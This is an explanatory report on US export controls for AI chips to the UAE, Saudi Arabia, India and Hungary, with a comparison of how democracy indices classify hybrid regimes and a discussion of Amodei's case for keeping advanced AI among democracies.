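# Hybrid and Competitive Authoritarian Regimes as AI Partners

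## The states in question and how access to AI chips is controlled

A hybrid regime combines democratic institutions, such as multiparty elections, with authoritarian rule. In a competitive authoritarian regime, a kind of hybrid regime, the opposition can really compete and sometimes win, but the government abuses its power to tilt the contest. Some such governments, and some outright autocracies allied with the United States, now buy the chips used to train and run advanced AI, or host the data centres that hold them. American decisions about exporting this technology have not followed the line between democracies and autocracies that people usually draw when arguing about who should have it.

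On July 10, 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and applies export controls, moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into Country Group A:5. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, describes A:5 as the group with the most favourable access to licence exceptions under American rules. The UAE has no competitive national elections. Eighteen months earlier, BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that sorted countries into tiers and left many democracies outside the top one. BIS never enforced that scheme, and although A:5 status covers many kinds of goods, AI chips bound for the UAE still need a licence unless the recipient is on an approved list. Both facts weaken the contrast a little, but it is still hard to explain the two decisions by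 a policy of favouring democracies over autocracies.

### Four states

The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. The United States named it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. G42, an AI company whose plans depend on American chips, is based there.

Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy and also holds no national elections. Its counterpart to G42 is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025. Humain received American permission to buy advanced chips in November of that year.

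India holds the largest multiparty elections in the world, and ruling parties do lose them. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, which bases its ratings on the judgements of thousands of experts, nonetheless classes India as an electoral autocracy, meaning its elections are not free and fair enough to count as democratic. The Wire's *Democracy Declines Globally, India Among Largest Electoral Autocracies* reports the 2026 rating. Other indices rate India as more democratic.

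Hungary belongs to the European Union and NATO. V-Dem classified it as an electoral autocracy under Viktor Orbán, according to bne IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates*. Orbán lost an election in April 2026 after 16 years in power. Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) reported that, with 99% of the votes counted, Péter Magyar's Tisza party had 138 of the 199 seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution.

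All four states are in between, but in different ways. Few dispute that the two Gulf monarchies are autocracies, but their alliance with Washington sets them apart from other autocracies. Raters disagree about how to classify India. Hungary has changed, so any label it received before April 2026 should be rechecked.

### What the chips do, and who has a hold on them

AI chips are processors built to do a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. A developer trains the model by repeatedly adjusting the weights using huge quantities of text, images or other data, and runs it by passing each user's request through them. Ordinary processors can do the same calculations, but far too slowly for large models. This processing power is called compute, and companies get large amounts of it by filling data centres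 with chips.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) that a one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000 chips. In November 2025 the United States allowed Humain and G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 7% of the number such a site would need.

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued that November, gives a military reason for governments to care where AI chips are located: with enough compute, a state or company can train and run models that help to develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. Even a host government that is not hostile can benefit from having the chips. The data centre stands on its territory, under its courts and police, and draws on its power grid. The host can press for its own agencies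 and companies to get priority access to the capacity, and foreign firms that run their services from the site have a reason to stay on good terms with it. In a crisis, it could cut the power or seize the building. It is uncertain how much leverage this gives the host. Soliman points out that AI chips have only a short period at peak performance before the next generation appears, so a government that seized a data centre and lost its suppliers would be left with ageing chips.

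AI chips can be owned by a company in one country, hosted in a second and rented to a customer in a third. For example, an American cloud company could own servers in Abu Dhabi and rent them to a bank in Nairobi. The owner has bought the hardware and can move or resell it. The host state has jurisdiction over the place where the hardware is located. The renter has only remote access, which it uses to send work to the chips and get the results back.

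Renting AI chips is nearly as good as owning them for training a model, but for years American law treated the two differently. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the difference to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a chip could therefore rent the use of one in a third country. BIS did not tighten its rules on such rentals until November 2026, when it said it aimed to bring remote access closer into line with the controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

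### Licences, exceptions and country groups

An export licence is government permission for a particular transaction. Most American goods leave the country without one. The Commerce Control List identifies sensitive goods and gives one or more reasons for controlling each, such as national security or missile technology. The Commerce Country Chart shows which of those reasons require a licence for each destination, as BIS's *Country guidance* explains.

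Where a licence is required, the seller may still be able to use a licence exception, which is a standing permission in the regulations to ship without applying if certain conditions are met. The exception that comes with A:5 status is called Strategic Trade Authorization. Exports under an exception are still controlled, since the seller must keep records and meet every condition, and breaks the rules if any condition turns out not to have been met.

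Country groups come in mainly at this point. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* (the EAR are the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers) gives their primary use as deciding whether an exception is available. Their secondary use is to mark countries for which particular end uses call for a licence. There are four groups:

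- Group A holds the members of four international export control regimes, in which supplier states coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, missile technology, chemical and biological materials, and nuclear goods. It also holds the countries eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization.
- Group B is a long list of countries that qualify for several exceptions and face a relatively lenient review.
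- Group D holds countries that raise a specific concern, with a column for each: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and American arms embargoes (D:5). China is in D:5.
- Group E holds states that the United States lists as supporters of terrorism or has placed under a unilateral embargo.

Group C is empty. The groups are not ranked, and a country can be in several at once. Israel, for example, is in A, B and D. The current table, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, lists Hungary, India and the UAE in Group A, but Saudi Arabia only in B and D. None of the column headings refers to elections or to how a government came to power.

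The regulations also distinguish between the parties to a sale. In the definitions BIS uses for licence applications, the purchaser is the party abroad that enters into the transaction, and an intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder, handles the goods on the way. The ultimate consignee receives the goods, and the end user uses them. One company often fills several of these roles, but a good deal of evasion depends on the end user being someone other than the party named on the contract.

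### One shipment, step by step

Suppose that an American manufacturer agrees to sell 1,000 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, to a company that is building a data centre outside Budapest. (The H100 dates from 2022 and is no longer the best chip on sale, but its figures are convenient.)

The seller first checks the item and the destination country. Chips of this class need a licence for countries in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or the less favoured A:6. Since November 2026 they also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American-headquartered company and the seller meets reporting rules. BIS chose those five because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there, meaning that controlled chips, or access to them, would pass to a buyer whom the rules exclude. Hungary and India are on neither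 list, so the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement for either. The seller would need a licence to send the servers to Riyadh, and also to Abu Dhabi unless the ultimate consignee and every end user were approved entities, meaning government bodies or companies that BIS has named as allowed to receive the chips without one.

A sale also needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or in Macau, wherever the buyer operates, including Hungary. This requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It did so because of questions, reported by Quartz (2026), over whether Chinese AI companies had acquired Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. The seller must also screen the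 parties against the government's lists of restricted persons. Favoured status does not remove this duty, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to continue full restricted-party, end-use and sanctions reviews for the Emirates.

The third check is on end use. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) sets out Part 744 of the regulations, which applies on top of the country rules and restricts, among other things, exports for certain military-intelligence purposes. The remote-access rule of November 2026 added a requirement to Part 744 that the seller obtain a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units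 of total processing performance, counted across a single data centre or several linked ones.

That unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The threshold therefore corresponds to about 758 such chips. The data centre outside Budapest would have 8,000. If its operator planned to rent a tenth of them, or 800, to a Chinese AI developer, the sale would need a licence even though the country and the buyer had both passed. An online shop's recommendation system would not count, because BIS exempts commercial recommender systems.

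If one of these checks shows that a licence is required and no exception fits, the seller applies to BIS, and an official decides whether to grant it. Approval can come with conditions. For Humain and G42, the Commerce Department made approval contingent on what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

Licence requirements can still apply after delivery. If the operator near Budapest signed up the Chinese developer a year after delivery, it would need a licence for the change of use, even if it had not been a party to the original sale. This looks like the hardest stage to police, because customs records cover server shipments but not tenant logins. BIS therefore has to rely largely on what data centres find out and report about their own customers.

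### Compute partnerships

In a compute partnership, one country allows its chips and cloud firms into another on a large scale, and the host offers investment, market access or security undertakings in return. The agreement is usually between two governments, with companies on both sides. The United States and the UAE signed a framework of this kind in May 2025. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions one of the UAE's commitments, to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States.

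The host gets chips it cannot make itself, foreign AI companies as customers, and a stake in an industry other than oil. On the American side, Soliman expects the Gulf approvals to set a legal precedent for much larger sales, give American cloud companies a secure base for serving Asia and Africa, and keep the region on American technology instead of Chinese. These gains are forecasts from his memo, in which he argues for such deals. He also calls the security and reporting requirements, as Commerce has stated them, a "vague mandate" and wants the department to publish them. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what Humain and G42 promised or whether they are keeping those promises.

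The official who decides on a licence thus bases the decision on the host's country groups, the buyer's ownership, the intended use and perhaps a partnership agreement. None of the checks described above depends on whether the host is a democracy. Those who think it should matter must be treating regime type as evidence about something else, which could be at least four things: whether the government will use the compute to repress its own people, whether chips or access will leak to a rival, whether the host will keep its commitments once the hardware has arrived, and whether anyone in the country can hold the government to account for misuse. A regime label could be good evidence on one of these questions and nearly worthless on another. What should an official infer from the label when the application concerns Abu Dhabi, Riyadh, New Delhi or Budapest?

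## What hybrid and competitive authoritarian regimes are, and how far the indices agree

An official can infer something from a regime label only if the label has a definite meaning and different raters would apply it to the same countries. There is little disagreement about Norway or Saudi Arabia. There is much more about countries with real but possibly unfair elections, such as India and pre-2026 Hungary.

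### Competitive authoritarianism

The political scientists Levitsky and Way introduced the term "competitive authoritarianism" in *The Rise of Competitive Authoritarianism* (2002). Their examples included the governments of Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. In such a regime, politicians on all sides treat formal democratic institutions as the main route to power, but the government breaks the rules so often and so seriously that the country falls short of a minimum standard for democracy.

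That minimum has four parts. Voters choose the executive and the legislature in open, free and fair elections. Virtually all adults can vote. The state broadly protects political rights and civil liberties, including the freedom to criticise the government. Elected politicians have real power to govern and are not controlled by generals or clerics. Democratic governments sometimes break these rules too, but Levitsky and Way no longer count a country as a democracy when the abuses are frequent and serious enough to create an uneven playing field between government and opposition. They set no numerical threshold, so two careful observers could disagree about the same country.

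On the other side lies full authoritarianism, where democratic institutions either do not exist or are a façade. To tell the difference, Levitsky and Way look at four arenas in which an opposition may still be able to contest power:

- In elections, the government may harass candidates, misuse public money or even falsify some results, but serious opposition parties run and the government cannot be sure of winning.
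- Legislatures tend to be weak, though an opposition with enough seats can block bills or use the chamber to publicise abuses.
- Judges face bribes, threats and dismissal. Because the courts are still formally independent, some judges rule against the government anyway.
- Independent newspapers and broadcasters operate legally. The government leans on them through state advertising, tax inspections and libel suits more than through outright censorship.

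Holding elections is therefore not enough to make a regime competitive. The 2002 article classifies Singapore in the 1990s as a façade regime, because its elections gave the opposition no meaningful chance of winning power.

Many observers expected regimes of this kind to disappear. *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2020) explains why they have not. In the 1990s, Western pressure pushed many full autocracies into allowing some competition. That pressure has since weakened, yet competition that is "real but unfair" persists, partly because many autocrats lack the police, party machine or money to shut their opponents out altogether, and partly because no alternative to multiparty elections has much legitimacy anywhere. The article also reports new cases in countries that started with strong democratic institutions. Orbán's Hungary is the most often cited.

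A hybrid regime may never become a democracy, which weakens the case for an exporter to be patient with it. In *The End of the Transition Paradigm* (2002), Thomas Carothers argued that fewer than 20 of the nearly 100 countries that policymakers then called transitional were clearly becoming democracies. He thought most of the others had settled into a grey zone and could stay there.

Later counts support Carothers. Freedom House (2026), a Washington organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, reports that 19 countries have dropped from its middle category to its lowest since 2005. *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), from the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a sister company of *The Economist*, reports that 13 countries have fallen from "hybrid regime" to "authoritarian" since the index began in 2006, while only seven have moved the other way. EIU also lists five countries,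 including Ghana and Malaysia, that rose from hybrid regime to "flawed democracy" and have mostly stayed there. Still, the hope that a hybrid regime will soon become a democracy is a poor reason to approve a chip sale to it.

"Hybrid regime" is a wider term than "competitive authoritarianism". It also covers countries where the military or clergy can veto elected politicians' decisions, and countries that hold competitive elections but deny a large part of the population the vote. Competitive authoritarianism matters most here because it is what people have in mind when they argue about India and Hungary.

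### V-Dem's decision rule

Levitsky and Way left scholars to classify each country by their own judgement. V-Dem instead uses a fixed procedure, Regimes of the World (RoW) (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg 2018), which sorts countries into four classes: liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy and closed autocracy.

V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions, many answered on a scale from 0 to 4. A statistical model then combines their answers, giving less weight to experts who seem less reliable. V-Dem's most important product, the Electoral Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1 and draws on 41 indicators in five groups: freedom of association, suffrage, clean elections, whether voters choose the officials who govern, and freedom of expression.

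The index is half an average of these five components and half their product, so one very weak component drags the score down. Suppose a country has 0.8 on all five. The average is 0.8 and the product is about 0.33, which gives an index of 0.56. If freedom of expression alone then fell to 0.2, the average (with equal weights, for simplicity) would be 0.68 and the product about 0.08, for an index of 0.38. A country can therefore score badly overall while running its elections competently.

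V-Dem then applies the following rule:

1. A country is a democracy if it scores above 2 on whether its elections are multiparty in practice, above 2 on whether they are free and fair, and above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index. If it fails any of these tests, it is an autocracy.
2. A democracy is liberal if it scores above 3 on transparent law enforcement, above 3 on access to justice for men and for women, and above 0.8 on an index of civil liberties and of checks on the executive. Otherwise it is an electoral democracy.
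3. An autocracy is electoral if it scores above 1 on multiparty elections both for the chief executive and for the legislature. Otherwise it is closed.

In an electoral autocracy, unlike a closed one, multiparty elections choose the rulers, at least on paper, but the country is not necessarily freer. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists Jordan as a closed autocracy with an Electoral Democracy Index of 0.28, and Russia as an electoral autocracy with a lower score of 0.17.

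V-Dem's "electoral autocracy" also differs in meaning from "competitive authoritarian". The class runs from Nicaragua, at 0.15, almost up to the democratic threshold. It includes both Hungary, where the opposition could and did win, and Russia, where it would be hard to find the kind of open arena that Levitsky and Way describe. An official who reads the V-Dem class as a description of how a country works will be badly wrong about one of the two.

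In a commentary in the same volume as Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between its regime classes "arbitrary" and point out that countries may be quite dissimilar within a class and quite similar across classes. The project's steering committee endorses the main indices but has not officially endorsed Regimes of the World. Lührmann and colleagues themselves concede that the 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, which is why they added the two separate election tests.

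### What happens near the threshold

The V-Dem model produces a best estimate and a range for every score. The range is wider where experts disagree or few of them rated the country. It covers 68% of the probability, or about one standard deviation either way. If the range crosses a threshold between classes, V-Dem keeps the country in its class but marks it as ambiguous.

Lührmann and colleagues use Macedonia in 2016 as an example. It scored 3.9 and 3.0 on the two election questions, well above 2, and 0.53 on the Electoral Democracy Index, so it was classified as an electoral democracy. However, the uncertainty range around the index score went down to 0.48. If the experts had rated press freedom slightly lower and the index had dropped by 0.04 to 0.49, still within that range, Macedonia would have been classified as an electoral autocracy. The United States lost 0.10 on the same index in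 2025, a much larger change, but was still classified as a democracy.

Several countries are closer to the dividing line than Macedonia was. In the 2025 tables, Nigeria, Malaysia, Zambia and Bosnia and Herzegovina all score 0.50 on the index to two decimal places, give or take 0.06. V-Dem classes Nigeria and Malaysia as electoral democracies, and Zambia and Bosnia as electoral autocracies. Malaysia's classification matters in practice because it is one of the five countries that BIS singled out for their diversion risk. A rule that favoured V-Dem's democracies would have favoured Malaysia because of a difference too small to measure.

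Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies worldwide. Thirteen of the democracies might be autocracies and eight of the autocracies might be democracies, so the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. Reporting this uncertainty is a reasonable approach, but it helps only readers who look at the ranges. News reports and policy arguments usually give only a country's category.

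### Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit

Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and up to 60 for civil liberties, then classes it as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Outside analysts propose the ratings, and advisers and regional specialists vet them. The published result is a consensus of the analysts, the advisers and Freedom House staff, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026*.

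Freedom House uses a weighted scale, so a country's status does not depend on its total score alone. Albania and Bhutan both have 69 points, but Bhutan, with 33 points in political rights to Albania's 28, is rated Free, while Albania is rated Partly Free.

Lührmann and colleagues object that Freedom House's Partly Free status leaves open which of these countries are democracies, so it is not simply another name for a hybrid regime or a weak democracy. When they counted only Free countries as democracies, Freedom House and V-Dem agreed on 88.8% of country-years (one country in one year). When they counted Partly Free countries as democracies too, agreement fell to 75.5%, because V-Dem classifies most Partly Free country-years as autocracies. A country can therefore be Partly Free in Freedom House and an electoral autocracy in V-Dem without the two ratings conflicting.

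EIU rates 167 countries and territories from 0 to 10 on elections, the functioning of government, civil liberties, political participation and political culture. According to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*, countries above 8 are full democracies, those between 6 and 8 flawed democracies, those between 4 and 6 hybrid regimes, and those below 4 authoritarian. Participation and political culture have no direct counterpart in V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, so a country with an engaged electorate and a harassed press may do better with EIU than with V-Dem.

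### The five countries compared

The table gives the ratings of the four states and the United States in the editions published in 2026. All the ratings describe 2025, before Hungary's election.

| Country | V-Dem class | V-Dem Electoral Democracy Index | Freedom House status | Points (political rights + civil liberties) | EIU class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Closed autocracy | 0.10 ± 0.02 | Not Free | 18 (5 + 13) | Authoritarian |
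| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 0.02 ± 0.01 | Not Free | 9 (1 + 8) | Authoritarian |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.38 ± 0.05 | Partly Free | 62 (31 + 31) | Flawed democracy |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | 0.42 ± 0.05 | Partly Free | 65 (24 + 41) | Flawed democracy |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.74 ± 0.05 | Free | 81 (32 + 49) | Flawed democracy |

EIU is the only one of the three with a class called "hybrid regime", and none of the five countries is in it.

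The raters agree completely on the two Gulf monarchies, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Neither is a hybrid regime under any of the definitions above, because neither chooses its rulers in multiparty elections. Saudi Arabia has the lowest Electoral Democracy Index of the 179 countries in the V-Dem tables, and China, at 0.07, scores between Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Freedom House gives China and Saudi Arabia the same total, 9 out of 100. These ratings cannot explain why Washington restricts chip sales to China but signs computing partnerships with the two Gulf states. Measures of regime type don't capture the Gulf states' alliance with Washington, so more classes or finer scores would not explain the difference.

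India and Hungary are harder to classify. V-Dem counts both as autocracies, while EIU counts both as democracies. V-Dem marks neither as ambiguous, because the upper ends of their ranges, about 0.43 for India and 0.47 for Hungary, fall below its threshold for democracy. Doubling the standard deviation, which gives roughly a 95% range, raises Hungary's upper end to about 0.52 but leaves India's below 0.48. On V-Dem's evidence, Hungary in 2025 was possibly a democracy and India probably was not. EIU's score for India, 6.96, is nearly a full point above its cut-off for a flawed democracy. Both classifications are fairly firm, and they differ because the indices measure different things and draw the line in different places.

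The indices do agree on the direction of change. EIU lowered India's score by 0.33 points in 2025, one of the largest falls of the year. The Indian government rejects such ratings altogether.

Freedom House rates both India and Hungary Partly Free, but their scores suggest different weaknesses. India has 31 of the 40 points for political rights, only one fewer than the United States, but just 31 of the 60 for civil liberties, where the United States has 49. Hungary has the opposite pattern, with 24 points for political rights and 41 for civil liberties. By these figures, Indians could vote a government out about as freely as Americans but had much less protection from the state between elections. Hungarians had more personal freedom than Indians but a more lopsided political system. The scores therefore suggest that AI surveillance is more of a concern in India than in Hungary, while the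 reverse is true of unaccountable rulers.

Raters disagree on whether India or Hungary is more democratic. V-Dem and Freedom House put Hungary slightly ahead. The International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance (International IDEA), an intergovernmental body in Stockholm, puts India ahead on representation, one of the categories it rates. Its *Annex A. Rankings* (2025) ranks India 73rd in the world and Hungary 82nd, with uncertainty ranges of 65th to 80th for India and 76th to 92nd for Hungary. These ranges overlap, as do V-Dem's, so nothing should be concluded from the order.

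One rater also disagrees with the others about the United States. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* cites the Polity Project, an older dataset, whose managers wrote in January 2025 that the country "is no longer considered a democracy". Polity no longer publishes regular annual updates.

Country totals hide most of this disagreement. V-Dem counts 87 democracies among 179 countries, and EIU counts 80 full or flawed democracies among 167, according to Democracy Without Borders, so both totals are just under half. But Nord and colleagues calculate that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies. India, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy, has about 18% of the world's population, so reclassifying it as a democracy would lower that figure to about 56%.

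### How often classifications agree

Five countries are too few to show how reliable regime labels are in general. Lührmann and colleagues compared V-Dem's division of countries into democracies and autocracies with six other datasets, over thousands of country-years. Each dataset differed from V-Dem's in between 6.9% and 11.5% of cases. Leaving out the cases that V-Dem marks as ambiguous reduced disagreement to between 3% and 8%. V-Dem was the stricter source in most of the comparisons. In 84% of its disagreements with the dataset of Carles Boix and colleagues, for instance, V-Dem classed the country as an autocracy and Boix classed it as a democracy. Chile between 1909 and 1949 is one such case, because Boix requires only that a majority of men can vote, and Chilean women could not.

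The rate of agreement is high partly because the sample includes many easy cases. Any sensible method will classify Sweden in 2000 as a democracy and North Korea as an autocracy.

The indices agree less when a comparison concentrates on the middle of the scale. Adrián del Río's *A 'cat-dog' called electoral autocracy* examines whether four well-known datasets identify the same regimes as electoral autocracies. Its sample of 1,201 country-years from 1980 to 2002 was limited to countries with more than a million people and to institutions that had lasted at least four years and produced an election, which removed many of the easy cases. Agreement between the datasets, measured by Scott's pi, was 0.34.

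The article describes this as a 34% probability that the datasets agree. That is a mistake, and it makes the result sound worse than it is. Scott's pi is agreement corrected for chance:

pi = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if the sources always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by guessing. Suppose that the datasets call half of all country-years electoral autocracies. Two sources that assigned the label at random in that proportion would both say yes a quarter of the time and both say no a quarter of the time, so chance agreement is 0.5. A pi of 0.34 then requires an observed agreement of 0.67:

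(0.67 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.34

Agreement between an average pair of datasets was about a third of the way from chance to perfect. This means the pair agreed on at least two-thirds of the cases. Chance agreement is lowest, at 50%, when the label applies to half the cases, and both chance and observed agreement would be higher if the label were rarer or more common.

The same formula makes the two studies roughly comparable. If 40% of the country-years in V-Dem's comparison were democratic, chance agreement would be 0.52, and an observed agreement of 90% would give a pi of about 0.79. Scholars agree well on whether a country is a democracy when all countries are included, but poorly on which countries belong in the class between democracy and outright dictatorship.

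Much of the low agreement comes from differences in approach. Two of the datasets judge the quality of elections and other institutions, and between them pi rises to 0.56. The other two classify regimes by who rules, such as a party or the military, and between them pi is 0.65. The second figure probably overstates agreement, since both datasets draw on the same underlying list of autocratic regimes. Even experts who use the same approach classify countries differently fairly often. Del Río found that only 23 of 96 countries were clear cases, with at least three of the four datasets in agreement. Cameroon, Malaysia and Singapore were the clearest. Levitsky and Way had called Singapore a façade, so even here the agreement is more on the label than on how the regime works.

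These data end in 2002 and do not include V-Dem's classes, so the figure of 0.34 does not directly apply to today's ratings. Still, there is little reason to think the problem has gone away. Lührmann and colleagues found that the share of countries that V-Dem could not confidently classify rose from under 6% in 1950 to almost 30% in 2016. More governments were keeping democratic institutions on paper while undermining them in practice, and the experts disagreed more.

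### Expert judgement or observable facts

All the ratings in the table depend on people's opinions. If experts read the same pessimistic news coverage, they may all rate countries too low, and averaging their ratings will not remove that shared error.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng made this case in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They collected facts that need little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, how large the winners' margins are, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. The global averages of these measures had changed little over the previous decade, while expert ratings had declined. Experts may have become more pessimistic or, as Little and Meng acknowledge, leaders may now undermine democracy by means too subtle for such counts to detect. Their findings concern global averages, and they did not deny that some countries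 had become less democratic.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues replied for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that the observable facts cover only part of what democracy means, that collecting them also involves judgement, and that there is little evidence of experts becoming more biased over time. The first point seems strong if one accepts the account of competitive authoritarianism above. A count of jailed journalists will miss a government that withdraws state advertising from a critical newspaper and sends in the tax inspectors. But abuses that are hard to observe are also hard for experts to rate consistently.

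V-Dem's recent data narrow the gap between the two sides. In their commentary alongside Nord and colleagues, the principal investigators separate the Electoral Democracy Index into its components. Among countries that still hold elections, average election quality has been flat over the past decade. The decline has come from freedom of expression and association, and more recently from coups. V-Dem's expert ratings and the observable record therefore both indicate that elections themselves have held up fairly well. They differ mainly on the press and civil society, where there is less to count.

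Relying on observable facts alone creates its own problems. A dataset by José Antonio Cheibub and colleagues counts a country as a democracy only if, among other things, power has changed hands under the same electoral rules that brought the incumbent to office. Anyone can check whether a country meets this condition, but Lührmann and colleagues point out that it classifies Botswana, South Africa and Namibia as autocracies for every year in the dataset, because one party kept winning. An unfair system can also meet the condition if the government rigs an election and still loses.

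India would easily pass such a test, since its ruling parties have lost national elections several times and handed over power. For an official who wants to know whether voters could remove a government that misused AI, that record may be better evidence than any index. It helps much less in judging whether Indian journalists could report the misuse, and for that the official has to rely on the experts.

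## The argument for keeping advanced AI among democracies

Regime ratings matter to AI policy mainly because some influential people want democracies to decide who gets advanced AI. The best-known case for this is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The essay proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would offer the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries in exchange for their support. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

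The argument needs at least four premises:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever controls it great military and economic power, and will make repression easier.
2. Democratic governments are less likely than autocratic ones to abuse that power.
3. Outsiders can tell democracies from autocracies reliably enough to act on the difference.
4. The countries that supply chips and models can withhold them from the states they want to exclude.

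Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if excluding a state does less harm than dealing with it. Supporters of engagement deny that it does, at least for states that might otherwise turn to China.

### How much power, and who would abuse it

Amodei describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that outperforms human experts, all working at once. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes a scenario with 100 million of them, 10 million for each task, such as military strategy, drone manufacture or weapons research. A country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

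A dictator today needs police, soldiers and censors to carry out repression, and there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), argues that AI could remove this check, because a government could monitor every conversation or fly armed drones with very few people involved.

A state that merely hosts data centres gets less of this power than one whose companies develop the models. Amodei writes in the January 2026 essay that a host government could in principle seize the data centres and use the AI inside them for its own ends, but that this would not enable it to build better models. He therefore considers host states a lesser risk than China, and thinks the data centres pose little danger unless they are very large. He still advises caution about putting very large ones in countries with weaker institutional safeguards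 and rule of law.

In the same essay, Amodei ranks the actors he worries about. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by "democracies competitive in AI", non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. The ranking takes account of capability as well as form of government, so it is consistent with the view that a democracy is less likely to abuse a given amount of power. But it implies that Amodei considers the United States a bigger worry than the UAE.

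He trusts democracies because they have safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own people. His American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military at home. He also warns that AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around these safeguards, and that some democracies are already letting them erode. The second premise therefore depends on working institutions, and a country can still be called a democracy for some time while its institutions decay.

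Current Affairs, an American magazine, calls Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic", with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other. His ranking shows that this is an unfair description of his fears. It is a better criticism of his remedy, since he would still arm the governments he ranks second, within limits they would have to accept.

The physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. All four premises assume that whoever holds the AI will be able to control it, and that assumption looks vulnerable. If they can't control it, winning the race to build it won't protect them. Amodei answers that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully. That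 only works if they do use it that way, and he concedes that American policymakers have largely rejected even the modest measures Anthropic has proposed.

### Sorting states and withholding access

The strategy mainly requires distinguishing the United States and its close allies from China, which every rater can do easily, so it doesn't depend on classifying every country correctly. Deciding which other countries the coalition should supply is harder. The coalition would leave out India if it followed V-Dem's ratings, but could include it as a founding member if it followed the EIU's.

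The most recent version of Amodei's argument, in his June 2026 essay, partly avoids this problem. The coalition starts with "ideologically aligned democracies" and then admits less aligned countries that are prepared to meet its standards. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those he proposes for the United States, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. A state's conduct could then make up for its regime classification, which makes the third premise much less important. Enforcement is the weak point, because each member would keep full authority over its own affairs and Amodei does not explain who would detect violations.

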